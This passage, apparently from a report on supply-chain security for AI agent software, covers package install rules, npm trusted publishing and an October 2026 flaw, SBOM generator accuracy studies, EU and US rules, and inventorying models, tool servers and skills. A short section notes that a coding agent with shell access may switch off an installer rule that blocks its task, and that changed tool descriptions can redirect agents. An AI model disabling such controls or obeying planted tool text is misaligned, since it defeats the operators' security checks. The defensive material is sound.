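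Both the update bot and the installer need the rule. Akaike (2026) found in *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age* that if only npm has it, Dependabot may propose versions that npm then rejects. A proxy and an installer can conflict in the same way if they measure a release's age slightly differently, and setting the installer's wait a day longer than the proxy's usually solves this. The installer also needs each file's upload time, which a proxy may not pass on, so a team should test the rule against its own proxy.

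The dates can also be misleading. For GitHub Actions (reusable build steps stored in repositories), Dependabot uses the date of the underlying commit, so a version released yesterday from a 100-day-old commit passes a seven-day rule. Whoever makes a commit can also set its date. Build steps therefore need a fixed commit hash, especially since the attack on LiteLLM began with a security scanner in its build pipeline.

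### Fewer optional dependencies and install scripts

A team can reduce its exposure to malicious releases by installing only the packages it needs. The attacker in November tampered only with the `agent-framework` meta-package, so a team that had instead installed `agent-framework-core` and the connectors it needed would have avoided both malicious releases without any other rule.

In pip and uv, teams can leave out optional dependencies by not requesting extras, which are the names in square brackets, such as `[all]`. In npm, `--omit=optional` and `--omit=dev` keep optional and development packages off the disk but still record them in the lock file. A program may fail if it needs a package that was left out, and some packages, such as pydantic, are nearly impossible to avoid in agent frameworks.

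Teams can also limit the code that runs during installation. Since version 12, released in July, npm runs dependencies' install scripts only if the project allows them (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). Most malicious npm releases have relied on such scripts, so this default should stop a large share of current attacks, at least until attackers move their code elsewhere. By default, npm skips scripts that aren't allowed and shows a warning, but with `strict-allow-scripts` it stops the installation. Python has no equivalent protection against `.pth` files, and the `--only-binary` option would not have stopped the LiteLLM or Microsoft stealers.

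### Trusted publishing and provenance

The remaining control concerns where a release came from. Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived tokens that attackers stole in several of the agent-library cases. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow file may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the build service issues a signed identity token that describes the run. If the signature is valid and the description matches the maintainer's settings, the registry returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

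npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes the credentials as impossible to steal or reuse, which is too strong. The stealer in `agent-framework` 1.26.2 could request identity tokens from inside GitHub Actions, and malware inside an approved publishing workflow could presumably do the same and publish before the credential expired. Still, a thief who finds nothing stored on a maintainer's laptop has a much harder job.

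The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, is more cautious about automation. Its *Publishing securely on npm* rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor login, as the most secure option for critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. As a compromise, npm now lets a workflow submit a release for a person to approve. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces tokens that can submit releases for approval but not publish them directly. These tokens can still change which existing version counts as "latest". From January 2027, npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor login.

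#### What an attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a release was built, including the repository and the workflow. npm creates one automatically for public packages released from public repositories through trusted publishing, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*. Users can verify attestations with `npm audit signatures`.

pnpm can also act on them during installation. With `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, it refuses a release that has weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, for instance when a project that always used trusted publishing suddenly publishes with a token. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* suggests exceptions for older versions that predate such evidence. The rule does nothing for projects that have never provided any. pip and uv do not appear to have an equivalent setting, so Python teams have to verify attestations in a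 separate step.

A valid attestation does not show that the code is harmless or that anyone authorised the build. Proulx (2026), writing for the security company BoostSecurity, reports that malicious releases in an attack on Red Hat's npm packages passed npm's trusted-publishing check with valid provenance. npm checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch it ran on. This was a throwaway branch, which the attestations recorded accurately but nobody looked at. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to an npm package with valid provenance.

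Maintainers can block releases from unprotected branches by filling in npm's optional "environment" field and limiting that environment to protected branches, as Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends. Users can check that the attestation names the branch the project normally releases from.

#### The npm flaw of October 2026

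In October, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker publish other people's packages on npm without stealing anything. npm identified the approved repository by its owner and name, even though GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Anyone could then register it, add a workflow file with the expected name and receive a credential to publish the package.

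Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, and carried out the whole attack on its own package. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the resulting release had a valid attestation. A check that compared only the repository's name would have accepted it. pnpm's no-downgrade rule probably would have too, since the approved repository had never published the package and the new release would often have had better evidence of origin than the old ones.

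Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced the fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it applied this to configurations already used to publish, but that may not matter much, because The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that only configurations never used to publish were open to attack. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

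GitHub also made npm reject identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments. npm already rejected tokens from workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`, the trigger that exposed Trivy.

### Coding agents and invented package names

A coding agent runs the same installers as a developer, so the same settings apply if the installers can find them. They may be missing from a fresh container if they are stored in a developer's home folder, so teams should put them in the container image. Even then, an agent that can run shell commands can add an option that turns a rule off, and it may well do so if the rule prevents it from finishing a task. The proxy and the firewall are therefore more dependable than settings on the agent's machine.

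Developers often start tool servers with `npx` or `uvx`, which download a package by name and run it, usually without reading the project's lock file. Naming an exact version in the command prevents unexpected updates to the tool server, but not to its dependencies.

Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the npm flaw, according to Adebayo. A tool on the customer's machines had to block the package because it was a real package that the registry had no reason to refuse.

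Most of the rules above give little protection when an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented. If nobody has registered the name, the install fails and does no harm. Once the attacker registers it, the lock file records the attacker's release with a matching hash. A minimum age helps only for the first week, and an attacker who expects models to repeat the same invented name can wait. The package can also have a valid attestation from the attacker's own repository.

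The better defence is for the proxy to let agents install any package the company already uses, including new versions, subject to the other rules, and to hold any unfamiliar package until somebody approves it. The reviewer should look for the package in the official documentation of the product it claims to support, because a plausible name and a tidy description are easy to fake. This slows agents down when they need a new package, but the number of requests should be manageable if they mostly reuse the same libraries. The company can also loosen the rule for agents that run in a sandbox without credentials.

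## Producing an accurate software bill of materials

Besides rules that limit which packages can be installed, a team needs a record of those that were. On 17 November, companies that use `agent-framework` had to find out whether any of their builds had fetched version 1.26.1 or 1.26.2 that evening. A team with an accurate SBOM for every container image could have checked with one search. In experiments on Python projects, many SBOMs were too inaccurate for this, often because the tools generated them from files that do not record which versions the installer chose.

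### What an SBOM should contain

The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published on 29 July with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 agencies from other countries. It replaces a 2021 document from another US agency that listed seven data fields. The new list has 17:

| | Carried over from 2021 | New in 2026 |
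|---|---|---|
| About the SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, format name, format version, generation context, tool name, tool version, SBOM version |
| About each component | Name, version, producer, identifiers, dependency relationships | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

A component is any piece of software that people can identify and track separately, usually a package. Its producer is whoever created it, so the producer of `agent-framework` is Microsoft, not PyPI. The generation context records whether the SBOM's author made it before, during or after the build. The SBOM's version is separate from the software's and changes when the author corrects or extends the SBOM.

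The biggest change is that the new document covers every component, including transitive dependencies at any depth, whereas the 2021 document required only top-level dependencies. CISA's reason is that if a component isn't listed, the recipient should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in it does not affect them. An SBOM that lists only top-level dependencies can't support that conclusion. An SBOM's author may link to separate SBOMs for some components instead of listing everything in one file, if the recipient can open all of them.

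SBOM authors should also mark each missing value as either unknown or withheld. The difference matters in an emergency, because a recipient can ask the supplier for a withheld version number but has to inspect the software to find an unknown one. CISA adds that a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

The guidance applies to all software, including AI systems, but is not legally binding. Separate guidance, which the next section covers, proposes extra fields for AI.

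### SPDX, CycloneDX and package URLs

Two file formats are widely used. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) comes from the Linux Foundation and has been an ISO standard since 2021. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and is standardised by the industry body Ecma. CISA advises organisations to accept either and has dropped a third format, SWID tags, because few tools support it.

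A package URL (PURL) identifies a component in one string. In `pkg:pypi/agent-framework-core@1.26.0`, `pypi` is the ecosystem, followed by the package's name and version. The ecosystem is necessary because an npm package can have the same name as a Python one. PURLs also identify operating-system packages, such as `pkg:rpm/almalinux/libssl3@3.2.0`, a library that AlmaLinux distributes. Ecma published a PURL standard in December 2025.

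The following shortened CycloneDX file describes an invented customer-support agent built on Microsoft's framework:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-13T09:20:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "post-build" }],
    "tools": { "components": [
      { "type": "application", "name": "example-generator", "version": "2.4.0" }
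    ] },
    "component": {
      "type": "container",
      "bom-ref": "support-agent",
      "name": "support-agent",
      "version": "3.2.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...41ab" }]
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "core",
      "name": "agent-framework-core",
      "version": "1.26.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/agent-framework-core@1.26.0"
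    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "msgspec",
      "name": "msgspec",
      "version": "0.20.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/msgspec@0.20.0"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "support-agent", "dependsOn": ["core"] },
    { "ref": "core", "dependsOn": ["msgspec"] }
  ]
}
```

- `bomFormat` and `specVersion` give the format and its version, so that other programs know how to read the file.
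- The first `version` is the SBOM's own. It would rise to 2 if the team corrected the file without rebuilding the agent.
- `timestamp` is the time of the last change to the SBOM.
- `lifecycles` holds the generation context. Here "post-build" means that the tool examined the finished image.
- `tools` names the generator and its version.
- `component`, inside `metadata`, is the software that the SBOM describes. Its hash is the image's digest, shortened here.
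- `components` lists the packages. Each has a `bom-ref`, a label that the rest of the file uses to refer to it.
- `dependencies` records which component needs which. It shows that msgspec is a transitive dependency, because the agent needs the core package and the core package needs msgspec.

A complete SBOM would also name its author and give each package's producer, licence and hash. It would be signed and list everything else in the image.

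### What a version range hides

Suppose the agent's list of requirements contains this line:

```
agent-framework>=1.26,<2
```

On 17 November, a build that started at 20:30 UTC would have installed version 1.26.0 from this line, one at 20:50 the malicious 1.26.1, and one at 21:15 the malicious 1.26.2. The line was the same each time, so a generator that reads only the source code can't distinguish the three builds. Some generators leave the version blank or copy the range. Others look up the newest version that fits, which can be worse. Such a tool would have found 1.26.0 on PyPI the next morning and listed it, even if the image built at 20:50 was still running with the stealer in it.

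The line also names only one package out of about thirty. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub's built-in generator lists transitive dependencies only when the package above them has a version, so a missing version can hide a whole branch of the dependency tree. For 62% of the 9,575 Python entries without a version that the study examined in GitHub's SBOMs, the project's requirements file named the package but gave no version at all.

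An SBOM made from a lock file avoids most of this problem, but it still misses any packages that an unpinned install adds to the container image.

### Generating, signing and keeping SBOMs

Drukarev (2026), in *CISA Releases the 2026 SBOM Minimum Elements*, compares the three stages for the vendor FOSSA. An SBOM made from source shows what the developers intended but may miss what ships. One made during the build is generally the most faithful, and one made afterwards from the finished product depends on what the tool can recognise. A team that builds its own agents can make all three:

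1. Before the build, generate an SBOM from the lock file and record the commit. Reviewers can use it to see which packages a proposed change would add.
2. During the build, generate another in the environment where the installer has just finished, so that it lists the versions the installer chose.
3. After the build, scan the finished image. This adds the operating system's packages, the Python interpreter and anything else that the recipe copied in.
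4. Compare the lists. A Python package that is in the image but not in the lock file may have come from an unpinned install. One that is only in the source list may be a tool that developers use for testing.
5. Sign the image's SBOM and store it in the registry next to the image, under the image's digest. It can't go inside the image, because adding a file changes the digest.
6. Make a new SBOM for every build and keep the old ones, including those for images that no longer run. A stealer in last month's image may have taken keys that still work.

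Tools can automate much of this. According to the vendor page *Generate, augment, enrich, and manage SBOMs in your CI/CD pipeline*, sbomify's tool makes SBOMs from lock files and Docker images, records the commit and lets a team add packages missing from the lock file.

A signature on an SBOM shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list is accurate. CISA leaves checks of accuracy and completeness outside its guidance. Recording the image's digest is just as important as signing the SBOM, because an SBOM tied only to a tag may later seem to describe a different image.

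The SBOM generator is itself a dependency of the build. Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM, is also one of the most popular SBOM generators. Teams should pin the generator's version and run it without publishing credentials. Some generators, such as cdxgen, may install a project's packages to work out its dependencies, and installation can run malicious code before anyone has screened it. Teams should run such a generator in an isolated runner, or give it a lock file and turn off installation.

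### How accurate the generators are

*SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) found that projects with the same dependencies could get different SBOMs depending on which package manager they used. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) found that such differences also affected the results of vulnerability scans. Syft and Trivy, which relied on static metadata, gave worse results than cdxgen. These tools have changed a lot since then, but newer tests have found similar problems.

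#### Disagreement between tools

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM generators on 3,287 projects in Python, Java and C or C++ in October 2024, and again a year later with the tools' new versions. The two runs produced 55,444 SBOMs. On Python projects, the package lists from each pair of tools overlapped by 10.1% on average in the first year and 8.4% in the second.

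Different versions of the same tool also produced different lists. On Python projects, the overlap between a tool's 2024 and 2025 lists averaged 47%. A team that updates its generator may therefore see packages appear or vanish even though the software has not changed. The new fields for the tool's name and version help explain these changes. Switching formats can have a similar effect, since GitHub's generator uses different data for SPDX and CycloneDX.

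These figures depend on how matches are counted. Wang and colleagues required a matching name and substantial agreement on the version or PURL. They found a 9% overlap between GitHub's and Microsoft's generators on Python projects, which rose to 17% when they compared names alone. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared the same two generators without versions and found that about 58% of Python components appeared in both lists. The counting rule explains only part of that difference, and the choice of projects and the averaging method may explain some of the rest.

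#### Comparison with what is installed

Comparing an SBOM with the packages actually in use is more useful than comparing two tools' outputs, because two tools can agree and both be wrong. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed 200 Python projects in fresh virtual environments and treated pip's list of installed packages as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues used the dependencies evident in 100 Python repositories. The first three columns of figures below come from Bhuiyan and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues.

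| Generator | Installed packages that it listed | Listed packages that were installed | Correct versions among the matches | Evident dependencies that it listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66% | 44% | 70% | 24% |
| GitHub | 57% | 34% | 22% | 59% (36 projects) |
| Syft | 34% | 13% | 31% | 12% |
| Trivy | 32% | 20% | 27% | – |
| cdxgen | – | – | – | 43% |
| ORT | – | – | – | 17% |

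Microsoft's tool, the best for installed packages, still missed a third of them. It also gave the wrong version, or none, for about 30% of those it found. Multiplying these two averages gives a rough estimate that it got both the name and the version right for slightly under half of the installed packages.

The two studies rank Microsoft's tool very differently because they use different criteria for a correct version. In the repositories that Wang and colleagues used, 74% of the dependencies had no stated version. For these dependencies, a tool got credit only if it left the version field empty, so Microsoft's tool, which fills in almost every version, scored badly. Bhuiyan and colleagues gave credit only for the version that pip had installed. The second test is more useful for incident response, because the team needs to know which version ran.

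These scores depend partly on the projects, because no tool can read an exact version from a file that doesn't contain one. For JavaScript, Bhuiyan and colleagues chose only repositories with a lock file. On these, GitHub's generator listed 87% of the packages and gave the right version for 90% of those it listed. Syft still listed only 40% of the packages, and Trivy 27%.

#### What lock files solve

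Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tested whether lock files remove the disagreement between tools. They collected 2,414 projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP and gave Syft and Trivy the lock files as input. The two tools produced identical lists of names and versions, and every entry matched the lock file. The Python results covered 1,997 dependencies in 65 projects.

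The 100% score shows only that both tools can copy a lock file accurately, because the lock file was also the standard of correctness. It doesn't show that the lock file matches the running software. The researchers used Trivy 0.66.0 and Syft 1.33.0, and later versions may behave differently. They left npm out after both tools produced empty SBOMs from npm's lock files, a format that both are supposed to support. Making an automated build fail when the SBOM is empty would catch this problem.

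Many Python projects have no lock file to start from. Only 23 of the 243 in the study had one. The package manager Poetry could automatically create one for 42 of the other 220 (19%). Other tools, such as uv, would probably work for many of the remaining projects, since Poetry does not support every way of building a Python project.

SBOMs can differ even when a project has a lock file. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) used lock files as the baseline for testing three generators on more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects, and found that most of the differences were systematic. The tools made different assumptions about which dependencies belong in an SBOM, how to name them and how to record where they came from. Zhou and colleagues compared only names and versions, and adjusted the names of some Ruby packages first, so their test would have missed several of these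 differences.

#### Effects on vulnerability findings

A missing version makes a vulnerability search much less precise. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python build tool, in the OSV database. The PURL for version 77.0.3 returned two vulnerabilities, but the same PURL without a version returned six, because the database then listed the known flaws in all versions. The effect would be worse with a malicious release. A versionless entry for `agent-framework` would match the advisory for November's attack in every project that used the package, including those that had never installed the two bad releases.

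Such a search can miss an entry that has no PURL. GitHub's generator gave every component a PURL, whereas Syft did so for roughly 60 to 90% of components, depending on the language, and Trivy for fewer. GitHub's SBOMs led to the most reported vulnerabilities in nearly every language, but some of those reports came from PURLs without version numbers, so the higher count is not a sign of accuracy.

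Even an SBOM with correct versions can lead to mostly false alerts. Zhou and colleagues scanned SBOMs made from lock files and checked 113 reported vulnerabilities in 16 projects by hand. Nine were real, so 92% of the alerts were false. In most of the false alerts, the project never called the flawed code, which is the problem reachability analysis addresses. In the four Python projects, four of 28 alerts were real. The sample is small, but it suggests that a team should work on filtering alerts as well as on the SBOM.

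CISA writes that tools have improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate SBOM data. The experiments contradict this for SBOMs made from the source code of Python projects. CISA's claim is more plausible for SBOMs made from lock files or inside the build environment. There is less evidence on finished images, though *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an earlier report that container SBOMs identified packages inconsistently.

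### Code that package metadata leaves out

A package can contain code from other projects that its metadata does not mention. Developers sometimes copy a few files from another library, and some Python tools, including pip and setuptools, bundle whole Python packages. CISA recommends treating copied code as a separate local version of the original project, with its own entry and a dependency relationship. Generators that rely on package metadata will miss this code, so somebody has to add the entry by hand. Many accuracy tests miss it too. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) criticises an evaluation method that counts only the components that package managers list.

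Compiled libraries are a more common case. Many Python packages rely on code in C or another compiled language, and their maintainers often bundle the compiled libraries in the wheel so that it works without a compilation step. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation calls these bundled libraries phantom dependencies, a term from Endor Labs. In *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, Larson (2025) found that 212 of the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI included system libraries that the popular tool auditwheel had bundled. The total number of packages with bundled libraries is higher because other maintainers use different tools or copy the files themselves.

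For example, the image-processing package Pillow bundles 16 such libraries, and the common scanners Syft and Grype found none of them. In 2023, attackers were exploiting a flaw in one of these libraries, libwebp, which they could reach through Pillow. An SBOM that listed only Pillow would not have matched the libwebp advisory.

*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages. Only 1,878 of them directly bundled libraries, but these affected 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies. The study checked for ten known flaws and found 39 packages whose current version contained a vulnerable library and whose Python code could reach the flawed function. These packages had more than 47 million downloads a month.

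A library's ordinary version number is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, because Linux distributions often add security fixes to an old version without changing that number. Debian 9's OpenSSL 1.1.0l, for instance, received fixes for 25 flaws after the original release. Of 241 Python packages that bundled OpenSSL's cryptography library, 179 appeared vulnerable to one flaw by version number. Accounting for such fixes reduced the count to 102.

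PyXSieve identifies a bundled library by hashing the parts that packaging leaves unchanged and looking up the hash in a database of old Linux packages. If there is no match, it reads the version from the library itself. On a test set of 217 libraries, it reported no false vulnerabilities, while at most 33% of each of the other four tools' reports were right. The correct answers used for scoring came from PyXSieve's own hash matching for 188 of the libraries, so the test favours it. The other tools' high false-alarm rate is still informative, because those tools ignored the Linux distributions' fixes.

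#### PEP 770

Recording a bundled library when building the package is easier than identifying it afterwards. Larson's *PEP 770* (2025), a Python standard accepted on 11 April 2025, reserves the folder `.dist-info/sboms` in every wheel for such records. The folder can hold one or more SBOMs in any format. The installer copies it to the user's machine with the package, and a scanner can read it there.

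Larson tested the idea by rebuilding Pillow with a development version of auditwheel that wrote such an SBOM automatically. A scanner then found all the bundled libraries. In *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson reports that auditwheel and two related build projects have since adopted the standard, and that more than 300 projects on PyPI were shipping the data within months of its acceptance. That is a small share of PyPI, but most maintainers will only need to update their build tools.

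The standard covers only a package's contents, not its dependencies, so a generator has to combine these embedded SBOMs with the ordinary metadata. The wheels of one release may contain different libraries for Windows, Linux and macOS, so a team should use the SBOM from the wheel it installed. The team should also check that its generator reads the embedded SBOM folder.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

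From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many products to draw up an SBOM. The Act covers hardware and software products and their remote data processing, as CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies" (Annex I, cyberresilienceact.eu). The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, and a separate duty to report certain incidents, covered in a later section, already applies.

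The EU Cyber Resilience Act does not require manufacturers to use SPDX or CycloneDX, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers need not publish the SBOM, but they must give it to market surveillance authorities on a reasoned request, according to the reference page *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*. A company that builds an agent only for its own use probably has no such duty, because the law concerns products that a manufacturer places on the market. The European Commission published guidance on the law's scope on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

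The legal minimum is much lower than CISA's. An agent product could meet it with an SBOM that lists `agent-framework` but leaves out msgspec, pydantic and everything else further down the dependency tree. That SBOM would be little help if somebody compromised one of the missing packages, so customers should ask for full coverage in their contracts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published practical advice for smaller companies on 22 October 2026, which also covers threats to the SBOMs themselves.

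US federal policy has moved away from uniform software security requirements. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office issued *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which cancelled two earlier memoranda. Agencies no longer have to collect signed statements from suppliers about secure development, and they can each decide whether to require an SBOM, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

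Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, as the law-firm alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate* points out. The memorandum also lists CISA's 2025 draft of the Minimum Elements as an optional resource, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). The final version from July has replaced that draft. A company that sells AI agents to the US government therefore has to check what each agency asks for.

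### Paperwork and practical use

Critics say that companies produce SBOMs for auditors and nobody reads them. The White House memorandum, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, criticized "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". That criticism was about suppliers' signed statements, but it could apply equally to an SBOM that a company makes only to satisfy a contract.

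In tests by Wang and colleagues, every tool filled in all the fields its format makes mandatory, which can make a poor software bill of materials (SBOM) look complete. One tool, ScanCode, found none of the known dependencies of 100 Python projects. Half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself and the other half listed only ScanCode, yet a buyer who checked only that each file was valid CycloneDX would accept all 100.

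SBOMs are also rare in open-source projects. SESAM's *Beyond just a list of dependencies* reports that only 0.56% of 26,823 GitHub repositories had an SBOM that served a real purpose, such as compliance or vulnerability management. This probably understates use, because companies would normally keep their SBOMs in private systems. By contrast, Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy, but a plan is weak evidence that an organisation uses its SBOMs.

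The Linux distributions Fedora and Red Hat provide better evidence. Larson reports that both adopted PEP 770 to reduce false alarms from vulnerability scanners. Fedora's packaging tools insert a small CycloneDX SBOM into each wheel they process, so a scanner can recognise the package as Fedora's own build and account for fixes that Fedora has added without changing the version number. This leaves people with fewer false alarms to investigate, even if they never open the SBOM.

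Evidence that SBOMs speed up incident response is harder to find. CISA states that organisations with SBOMs can respond to a new vulnerability significantly faster, but gives no measurements. A team can test this on its own systems by picking a package deep in the dependency tree, such as msgspec, and timing how long it takes to list every image that contains a particular version. It should then open a few of those images, and a few that the search left out, and compare their installed packages with the SBOMs.

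## Listing models, tool servers and prompts as well as packages

An SBOM can list every package in an agent's container image and still omit much of what determines the agent's behaviour. The example support agent from the previous section also needs a model, instructions and tools, some of which run on other companies' computers. If one of these components turns out to be malicious, a search by package name may not find the agents that use it.

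### What a package inventory leaves out

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that a tool server is more than an installed package. The server's tool names and descriptions become part of the model's input, so changing one sentence in them can change the agent's actions. Changing a sentence in a skill can have the same effect. A skill is a downloadable set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

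| Item | Stable version | Hash | What an investigator cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Yes, if the team records the exact revision | Yes, of the weight files | Which agents ran a tampered model file? |
| Hosted model | Only the provider's name for it | No | Which model produced this reply? |
| Local tool server | Yes, as a package | Yes | Which agents started the malicious release? |
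| Remote tool server | None the user can check | Only of the tool list it sends | What did the agent send there, and what instructions came back? |
| Skill | Sometimes | Yes, of its files | Which agents have the harmful copy? |
| Prompt | Yes, if kept in source control | Yes | What was the agent's task that day? |
| Dataset | Yes for a fixed file, rarely for a live document store | Yes for a fixed file | Which agents read a poisoned document? |
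| Permissions | Only if the team keeps them in a versioned file | Yes, of that file | What could an intruder reach through the agent? |

Operators cannot hash the weights of closed models such as Claude or Gemini because they never receive them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests using a certificate from the provider instead, which ties the model's name to a versioned endpoint. Until providers issue these certificates, operators can at least record a dated model name rather than an alias that the provider may later point to a different model.

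Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that pinned tool servers silently fetched new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight. The inventory therefore needs to include each server's whole dependency tree.

An inventory that contained the text of prompts or the keys themselves would be worth stealing. Recording a hash of each prompt and what each credential allows is enough.

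### The G7 guidance

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, written by cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements in seven groups, which supplement the ordinary SBOM fields:

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM's author, signature, tool and timestamp |
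| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flow, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, hash, training, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, hash, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

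All 50 elements are voluntary. The group also considered an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, which would help people judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out partly because jurisdictions may handle the matter differently. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

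The guidance fits a model better than an agent. It has no separate element for prompts, skills or an agent's permissions. A remote tool server could go under "system components" or under "system data flow", whose examples include the interfaces of external services. Two suppliers could follow the guidance and still list the same server in different places, which would make their SBOMs harder to search together. Several elements may also consist of a link to documentation, and the linked page can change after the author has signed the SBOM.

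CISA's general guidance from July does not fill these gaps. It adds no fields for AI and allows an SBOM to exclude non-code files, so an SBOM that follows it may leave out every prompt and the text of every skill.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX represent these items

Both of the main SBOM formats can describe models and datasets, but they differ on the other parts of an agent:

| Item | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
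|---|---|---|
| Model | `AIPackage`, in the AI profile | Component of type `machine-learning-model`, with a model card |
| Dataset | `DatasetPackage`, in the dataset profile | Component of type `data` |
| Remote tool server | No dedicated class | Entry under `services`, with its address |
| Skill or prompt | Ordinary file with a hash | Ordinary file with a hash |
| Permissions | No dedicated field | Custom properties |
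| Autonomy | `autonomyType` | Custom properties |

A profile in SPDX is an optional set of fields for one kind of content. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 already has a place for the autonomy information that the G7 left out. According to *AIGen* (2026), few tools can fill in this profile automatically. The paper presents one that collects the data from MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects.

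CycloneDX suits an agent with remote tools better because it has a `services` list, but it leaves some choices to the SBOM's author. For example, *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for the SBOM-checking tool sbomqs, puts details of how a model was made in either its model card or custom properties. For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines a CycloneDX 1.6 list with each skill's name, version, content hash, declared permissions and dependencies. Existing tools such as Dependency-Track, which searches SBOMs for vulnerable components, can read such a file but may well ignore custom properties.

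### Extending the support agent's SBOM

The following entries add a hosted model, a skill and a remote tool server to the support agent's CycloneDX file. All the names are invented, and the existing package entries are unchanged.

```json
{
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "model",
      "supplier": { "name": "Example AI" },
      "name": "example-chat",
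      "version": "2026-10-01",
      "properties": [
        { "name": "example:weights-hash", "value": "unknown" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "file",
      "bom-ref": "refund-skill",
      "name": "refund-skill.zip",
      "version": "1.3.0",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51be...07fd" }],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "example:permission", "value": "read orders" }
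      ]
    }
  ],
  "services": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "mail-tools",
      "provider": { "name": "Example Mail" },
      "name": "mail-tools",
      "endpoints": ["mail-tools.example/mcp"],
      "authenticated": true,
      "x-trust-boundary": true,
      "properties": [
        { "name": "example:tool-list-sha256", "value": "c07a...9e12" },
        { "name": "example:tool-list-read", "value": "2026-11-13T09:20:00Z" },
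        { "name": "example:permission", "value": "send email" }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {
      "ref": "support-agent",
      "dependsOn": ["core", "model", "refund-skill", "mail-tools"]
    }
  ]
}
```

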